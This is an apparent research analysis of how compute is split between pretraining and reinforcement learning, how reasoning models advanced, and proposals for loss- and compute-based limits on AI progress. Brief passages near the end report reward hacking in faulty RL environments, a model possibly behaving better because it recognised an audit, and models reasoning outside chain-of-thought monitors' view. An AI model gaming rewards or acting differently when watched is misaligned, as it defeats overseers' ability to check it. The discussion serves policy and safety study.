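Shen and colleagues counted FLOP rather than chip time, so their shares of 20% to 28% fit the first column best, where they imply factors of 25 to 39. DeepSeek's case is simpler because it reported hours. If the best share for RL were a quarter of the budget, R1-Zero could have used about nine times as much RL as it did, compared with 26 times if RL had matched pretraining.

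A hundredfold increase is therefore hard to justify from the published experiments, while a tenfold one looks sensible unless RL runs very inefficiently. Still, going too far would have done limited harm. By the cube-root rule, an equal split is worth about 16% less than the best split, measured in pretraining compute, and the chess results also changed little near the best split. A developer that couldn't measure the best share had more to lose by staying at 1% than by splitting compute equally.

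A developer that already has a finished base model only has to choose between more RL on that model and an earlier start on the next one. This can justify spending a share of compute on RL well above what would be best for a model trained from scratch, but only up to a point, because the run's performance will eventually approach a ceiling.

Only an experiment near the frontier could show how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL for the largest models. It would have to start RL from several base models with different amounts of pretraining and continue each run until performance began to level off. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design on a small scale to compare divisions of compute between mid-training and RL. It converts RL compute into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens, then gives RL 20%,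 50% or 80% of the same budget. It also includes runs that use only mid-training or only RL.

Repeating the chess study's 36 combinations at 10²⁶ FLOP each would cost more than $6 billion at DeepSeek-V3's price per FLOP. A company could save money by taking several base models from one pretraining run, but Qi and colleagues found that models taken from the middle of a long run did worse than models from shorter, completed runs. In their mathematics test, Shen and colleagues addressed this by giving each intermediate model a short final phase of pretraining before fine-tuning and RL.

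Such an experiment would also need a growing supply of tasks. Khatri and colleagues kept the problems fixed, so their ceilings show what happens when a developer adds compute alone. Frontier companies add new environments as they add compute, and nobody has published a curve for that case. If new tasks keep raising the ceiling, the best RL share could be far above a quarter. If the ceiling depends mostly on the base model, additional RL compute could stop producing useful gains long before it matches pretraining compute.

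## What the shift gained, and how pretraining came back in 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their main models, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. RL doesn't affect these losses, so if two models have the same loss but very different abilities, most of the difference probably comes from what the developer did after pretraining. The published losses include several such pairs from the period when RL compute was growing fastest. They also show that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, after many people had decided it had little room left to improve.

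### Equal losses, unequal scores

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss with the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the model's overall loss is the average across every token in the test text. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.904, or about 40%, for the correct next token.

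To compare abilities, Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The underlying method, item response theory, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best explain all the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related index of mathematics questions. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

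1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, the method can score a model from any subset of the tests, so models don't all have to take the same ones. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

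According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organization, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Its scores are not strictly comparable with the public version's, but for the models below, the two agree to within two and a half points.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 to 129.4 |
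| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The losses and Anthropic's scores come from Kaplan's post, as 机器之心 reports them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the same figures, rounded slightly more. The Claude losses look much lower than OpenAI's only because each company tests its models on its own code. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the units also differ, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

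The score rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 with no change in loss. It rose another 6.5 points from o1 to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. OpenAI instead used a much larger pretraining run for GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base than o3 but scored 12 points lower. At Anthropic, the score rose 2.9 points from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet, neither of which was a reasoning model, and 7.6 points from 3.6 Sonnet to Claude 3.7.

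These figures allow a rough comparison of the gains from a tenfold increase in compute at each stage. Nesov put GPT-4.5's pretraining at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4o's was probably 2 to 4 × 10²⁵, so GPT-4.5 used 8 to 15 times as much, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. That is about 8.5 to 11 points per tenfold increase in pretraining, compared with 6.5 points for the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3. On the public index, the same calculation gives about 7.5 to 10 points for pretraining and 4.4 for RL. A tenfold increase in RL therefore added roughly 45% to 75% as many points as a tenfold increase in pretraining, well above the one-third that Ord's figures imply. In the simple model of a training budget, that would put the best RL share between about 31% and 43%.

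This estimate probably overstates RL's advantage over pretraining, because it attributes all of the improvement between o1 and o3 to RL compute and assumes that GPT-4.5 was an efficient run. But RL used so much less compute that it would still have an advantage even if the estimate were off by a sizable amount. If o1's RL used 5% as much compute as its pretraining, then o3's tenfold increase in RL compute took less than half the compute of one GPT-4o-sized pretraining run, compared with at least seven such runs for GPT-4.5's extra pretraining.

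### What else changed between the models

The equal losses make it unlikely that a better base model explains the gains, but they don't show how much came from RL compute, better RL methods, better training data or longer thinking. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, developers increased RL, began training models to write out their reasoning, and gave them more inference compute.

The step from GPT-4o to o1 was largely a change of method, and no amount of extra compute would have produced the same gain with a method that didn't work. The step from o1 to o3 is better evidence about the effect of compute, because both models used the new method and OpenAI's chart shows a tenfold increase in compute. But OpenAI also had several months to improve its tasks and algorithms, so compute may not explain the whole gain.

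Scores can also rise without long reasoning, though by much less, as they did with Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic may have improved the data, the RL or both. A company could even have improved its pretraining in ways that didn't show up in the loss, since a base model can get better at mathematics without getting better at predicting the company's code.

The models also used a lot of thinking time to reach these scores. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at their "high" settings and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for up to 64,000 tokens. Neither index adjusts for the cost of an answer, so a model that needs 30 times as many tokens as another to do equally well gets the same score. For a company paying to serve the model, the gain was smaller than the scores suggest.

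Ivanov's later paper, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much of the progress since 2025 came from outside pretraining. Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models, from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's public index score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress came from something other than lower loss.

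RL is a large part of that half, as are better data and longer thinking. Some of it may also come from open-weight developers training on the output of closed models, which would make their own post-training look more productive than it was. All 19 were reasoning models, so the test leaves out the first jump from GPT-4o to o1. The test suggests that even after reasoning models arrived, better base models contributed about as much to progress as everything else together.

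### What the gain was worth in pretraining compute

Before the losses came out, Epoch AI had estimated the value of reasoning training in another way. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating earlier GPT models' test scores to their pretraining compute, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with about 10 in the middle.

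The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. Epoch AI thought that, at least on these tests, the improvement was plausibly larger than the improvement from the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use.

Epoch AI's estimate can be checked against GPT-4.5, which had roughly ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute but still scored 5.5 points below o1 on Anthropic's index. If each order of magnitude of pretraining adds 8.5 to 11 points, matching o1 would have taken 25 to 70 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. That is above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range.

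The benefit was uneven. About 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Gains were hard to see in creative writing and in GeoBench, which asks a model to guess where a photograph was taken, while scores on most other tests rose by more than five percentage points. OpenAI reportedly found little benefit from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. Tests with checkable answers are the easiest to train on and to run, so an index built from them may exaggerate the gain for other kinds of work.

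Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain. It had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on, and it ignored other improvements in algorithms, which could have made the estimate too low. The figure of ten also reflects the introduction of a new method. A developer that went from almost no useful RL to a small amount gained 15.5 points, and multiplying that amount by ten added 6.5. Projecting the first gain onto the next tenfold increase would have predicted more than twice the improvement OpenAI got.

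### Whether progress jumped

If RL brought such large gains with so little compute, AI progress as a whole should have sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI looked for a change by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record on the index. The best fit put the break at April 8, 2024. The top score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The same method gives a 40% speedup in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

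The April date doesn't rule out RL as the cause, even though the whole 90% interval for the break, March 2023 to August 2024, falls before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The break was dated by fitting two lines that have to meet, which can represent a change in slope but not a sudden jump. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points higher on the day o1-preview came out. Extended backward, the two lines cross in early February 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model. A method that allows only a change in slope would therefore date the break too early even if reasoning models had caused all of it.

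Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allow for a jump between the two groups, predicted best on the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had an initial jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast, though other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on any single measure.

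Progress didn't speed up on a fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work recent RL has aimed at. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

The models without reasoning complicate this account because their progress was uneven. Their best public score barely rose in the first year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose 11 points in a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. A single line through all these models averages out the difference, giving about 6 points a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found it ironic that the faster trend began in early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

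Some of that gain may come from RL, since developers could use it on programming tasks without teaching a model to write long chains of thought. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by several points in either direction, so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. The evidence for the initial step of almost five points is stronger than the evidence for any breakdown of what caused the faster pace that followed.

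Five points is about nine months of progress at the older rate, in line with Nesov's expectation that the RL scale-up would gain less than a year. But on the public index, the faster pace continued after RL had caught up with pretraining. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By then, pretraining had started to improve again.

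### The fall in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models because he thinks progress in pretraining is the key to understanding progress in AI. In his view, most other techniques harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI's own loss curve gave little support to that view until 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

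Pretraining loss began to fall faster with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732. The typical probability that OpenAI's models assigned to the correct next token rose from about 41% with o3 to 47% with Astra.

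METR estimated the speedup at 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心, but found no speedup of that size in the capabilities index. The same drop in loss evidently does not always bring the same gain in ability. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a drop of 0.028 in loss came with 10 more points. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points from pretraining alone. Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, only 27 points above o3, and some of those points must have come from RL. Either later reductions in loss brought less ability, or the published losses exaggerate how much the base models improved.

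Ord suspected the second explanation. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so the curve could fall faster than the models' general ability to predict text improves. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubted that an artifact explained the curve's shape but thought it possible.

Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring. He calculated losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. But he tested open-weight models, and OpenAI may have changed its training data more than those models' developers did.

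A change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI introduced a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which makes tokens longer on average. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high next to GPT-4's, and pretraining would have improved more from 2023 to 2024 than the curve shows. The change would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 if all three use the newer tokenizer.

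Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled, far less than OpenAI's sevenfold increase. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of 0.020 a year. By November, its strongest internal model had reached 0.225, a rate of about 0.043 a year. This supports the idea that pretraining improved faster in 2026, but it doesn't answer Ord's objection, because Anthropic also measures loss on code.

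Mythos Preview also brought an unusually large rise in ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecasting newsletter's analysis of Anthropic's chart, puts it at about 161 points, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The analysis notes that a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Fable 5 then scored 169.9 in June with exactly the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview. Unless Anthropic recalculated its index in between, work after pretraining added almost nine points in two months, so better base models had not made post-training less useful.

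Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, which helps explain how most of the Claude models of 2026 could take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. By his account, pretraining improved mainly because developers got more out of each FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind its curve. Raschka wanted a version of the curve with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of its fall came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

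### Whether pretraining compute had been free to move

GPT-4.5 is a counterexample to the claim that pretraining had stalled by late 2024, which OpenAI's flat curve seems to support. If pretraining had stalled, a company could have moved its compute to RL and lost nothing. But GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, about the level of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI could already train a better base model, but it built its main products on smaller ones because RL was a much cheaper way to improve them. Raschka had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become boring, while RL got the attention.

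Moving compute to RL therefore sacrificed a modest amount of performance from pretraining. A developer that starts with 2% of its compute budget in RL and moves to parity gets 25 times as much RL compute and about half as much pretraining compute. At the rates estimated from OpenAI's models, it loses 2 to 3 points from pretraining and gains 6 to 9 from RL. The net gain of roughly 3 to 7 points equals three to six months of progress at the recent pace. This assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds as many points as the one from o1 to o3, which overstates the gain if RL levels off.

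The improvement in pretraining in 2026 doesn't prove that companies had moved too much compute to RL. In the simple model of a training budget, a better pretraining algorithm improves the result equally at every split, so the best RL share stays the same. That share would fall only if additional pretraining compute had become more valuable relative to additional RL compute.

Researchers also need compute for experiments to find better pretraining algorithms. OpenAI's base models barely improved while it was building up RL, and they began to improve about six months after its RL compute may have matched GPT-5's pretraining compute. The company may have neglected pretraining research and then returned to it as RL came to need more compute. It may equally have worked on pretraining all along and found better methods only in 2026. If it did neglect that research, moving compute to RL set OpenAI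 back by more than the 2 or 3 points lost on a single model, because it also delayed later, better base models.

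## Whether limits on pretraining would push compute into reinforcement learning

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss shared limits on how fast their models may advance, and the most prominent proposal relies on a measure of pretraining. A rule that caps only pretraining leaves the freed compute available for reinforcement learning (RL). Suppose a developer splits 100 units of compute equally between pretraining and RL, and a new rule allows only 20 units for pretraining. Unless another rule prevents it, the developer can move the 30 freed units to RL, increasing RL compute from 50 units to 80.

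A limit on pretraining loss could also push compute into RL, even if it didn't restrict compute directly. Once a base model reaches the lowest loss allowed, the developer gains nothing by pretraining it further. As algorithms improved, reaching that loss would take less compute, leaving more for RL each year.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on November 22, 2026, in the post that published the company's losses. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the main passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on the first in a series of limits and commit to staying within it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought.

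He expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November. If loss keeps falling at the 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

Loss has some advantages as a measure. According to 机器之心, Pachocki favors it because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as ordinary tests do, and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. A developer can also measure loss before RL begins.

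Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki himself named. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't translate into specific tests of what a model can do, they miss advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The third is the RL objection, but Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which could include one that captures RL.

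It looks possible to compare loss between models that split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. An unadjusted limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and Ivanov did so for 19 open-weight models.

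Zach Stein-Perlman commented on Davidmanheim's post to ask whether OpenAI meant to allow all post-training. Davidmanheim agreed that any limit on pretraining alone would be fundamentally insufficient.

### Why Anthropic objected to a limit on loss alone

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail. One is that loss doesn't reflect gains from RL. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

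A developer could also easily make its loss look worse than it should. It could change how the size of the updates shrinks toward the end of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective, with little harm to the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice anything so blatant, but that it may be unclear whether subtler changes count as cheating.

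Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit would change how companies train. He expects them to build smaller, cheaper base models and put them through very heavy RL. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, so that a model would keep learning from text after the developer had recorded its official loss.

He thinks this could be more dangerous than letting pretraining continue. Anthropic post-trained four models with different base models at about the same time, then used an automated audit to score them for misaligned behavior, with lower scores being better.

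| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the audit. The comparison varies the base model rather than the amount of RL. It suggests that stronger base models are easier to align, but it doesn't test what happens when a developer gives a weak one much more RL.

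Kaplan relies on Anthropic's experience for this. The company runs thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in even one can encourage reward hacking. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. Xiaomi's trouble with cheating during RL fits this account, although its base model was not especially small.

Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining has its own danger. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor the chain of thought see less of what the models are doing. Kaplan responds that the models used as monitors will improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's wording allows for additions like these, so the two mainly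 disagree about how much to rely on loss.

### How compute thresholds count reinforcement learning

Existing laws set their thresholds by training compute instead of loss. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both place extra safety duties on developers that cross 10²⁶ FLOP. Under SB 53's definition of a frontier model, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer.

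A threshold that counts RL and pretraining compute equally doesn't favor RL the way a limit on pretraining would. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold has no reason to change its split between the two, except that its total compute budget is smaller.

But equal amounts of compute can add very different amounts of ability, as Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind explained in a joint 2025 article. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, and the total was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Then o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH level 5, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thought o1's reasoning training had probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

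GPT-4o's pretraining probably took 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another 10% would bring the total to 2.2 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, less than half the California threshold. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME in 8,000 steps of RL. Epoch AI's article put that RL at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute, while DeepSeek's published settings imply less than 3%. Even with the higher figure, pretraining and RL together took less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

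Low chip utilization makes RL look even smaller under a law that counts FLOP. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a base model took 8 × 10²⁵, which leaves 2 × 10²⁵ for RL. If a GPU-hour of RL does a twelfth as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining, as it did at DeepSeek, the developer could spend three times as many GPU-hours on RL as on pretraining, or three-quarters of the total, without exceeding the threshold.

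Some of the compute that supports RL may not count toward regulatory thresholds. Epoch AI noted that existing rules left out the training and running of reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL. They also usually left out the compute behind a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. The AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. Generating such data for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. A company close to a threshold would have a reason to move work into activities the rule leaves out.

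Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cover a model the size of GPT-4o before any RL. It would not cover Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose pretraining took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if RL had added as large a share of the FLOP as of the cost. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

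Epoch AI nevertheless saw good reasons to keep using compute thresholds. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, auditors can check the figure afterward, and it is comparable across companies. A threshold also only has to identify the models that need closer scrutiny. Small RL runs make it less reliable even for that, because they can turn an unremarkable model into a leading one without changing its legal status.

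### Publishing how companies use their chips

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting what companies do with all their chips. Each company would keep a database of its workloads, recording the GPU-hours, the type of chip and who ran the job. Research entries would also list the code and datasets, and entries for running a model would show whether its output feeds into training.

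The company would convert the total into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the work into categories. About every two weeks it would publish the shares, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. In one invented example, the company reports:

- 64% for capabilities research and development
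- 19% for serving customers
- 2% for serving customers when the output is also used to improve models
- 4% for other research
- 4% for checking for misuse
- 7% idle

Capabilities research covers anything that makes models more capable, including pretraining, RL, experiments and data generation. Dean and Larsen classify RL rollouts as internal inference, but rollouts that help train a more capable model still count toward capabilities. If the company in the example moved a fifth of its chips from pretraining to RL, the published figure would stay at 64%. The report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects, but only from outside capabilities research.

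The public would therefore not see the shift, but an auditor with access to the database probably could. A pretraining job would list a large collection of text, while an RL job would list environments and link to rollouts that feed into training. Publishing separate figures for the two stages would require little extra record-keeping, though companies would have to agree on how to classify mid-training and similar stages.

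A limit on all capabilities compute would leave no uncapped stage to move machines into, so the missing detail matters less for slowing AI down. Counting GPU-hours also avoids the problem that RL looks small when measured in FLOP. But the proposal would create a compute overhang of its own. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66% to 20% and uses more chips to serve customers. If the agreement ended, the company could raise its capabilities compute 3.3-fold with machines it already had.

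### What a shift to reinforcement learning could add now

In 2024, a limit on pretraining could have freed dozens of times as much compute as RL was using. A developer that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining can only double its RL compute, even if it gives up pretraining completely. The table shows the gain from giving up pretraining at different starting splits between the two. The estimates are based on the assumptions that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4.4 to 6.5 points on a capabilities index, as the step from o1 to o3 did, and that the compute figures for both pretraining and RL measure chip time.

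| RL compute before the shift, compared with pretraining | Largest possible increase in RL | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 times | 9 to 13 |
| 5% | 21 times | 6 to 9 |
| 17% | 7 times | 4 to 5 |
| 100% | 2 times | 1.3 to 2 |

The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year, so the gain for a developer at parity equals 1 to 1.5 months of progress. For a developer that started at 1%, it would have equaled at least 7 months.

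A small real example is Anthropic's delay of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic says it is turning its attention to security and alignment research. If a company gave the time to RL instead, the gain would depend on how much RL it had already done. If its RL run had already occupied the cluster for 100 days, another 42 days would add about one point. If the run had taken a single day, as it might have in 2024, the same 42 days would multiply RL compute by 43 and add about 7 to 11 points.

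A lasting limit would also redirect new machines to RL. Suppose a developer that uses equal compute for pretraining and RL increases its total compute fourfold in a year. Both stages would grow fourfold without a limit, but RL would grow sevenfold if pretraining compute were held constant. That RL growth would add 5.5 points on Anthropic's index, compared with 9 to 10.5 points from growth in both stages without the limit. The limit would therefore push a lot of compute into RL but still remove 40% to 50% of the gain from larger runs.

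Ivanov reached a similar figure from his open-weight models, concluding that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. His range for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%. He was not sure the result would apply to the leading closed models, especially if post-training became the only way left to improve them.

A limit might slow progress less than this because companies would move researchers as well as chips to reinforcement learning. Claude Fable 5's gain over Mythos Preview at equal loss suggests that post-training could still improve models a lot in mid-2026. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI that does AI research better than any human. Such an AI could find other ways to make progress under the limit.

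Yet performance levels off during RL runs, and in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a better base model raised the ceiling. A fixed limit on loss would largely prevent developers from raising the ceiling this way. The limit would therefore slow progress more in its second or third year than in its first, unless new tasks and methods kept making RL more productive.

Companies could meanwhile keep looking for better pretraining methods without using them in a large run. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that Anthropic also raised this concern, and that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. A company that left the agreement could then apply those methods all at once and move its RL machines back to pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss, because the delay would be useful in itself,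 but they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.
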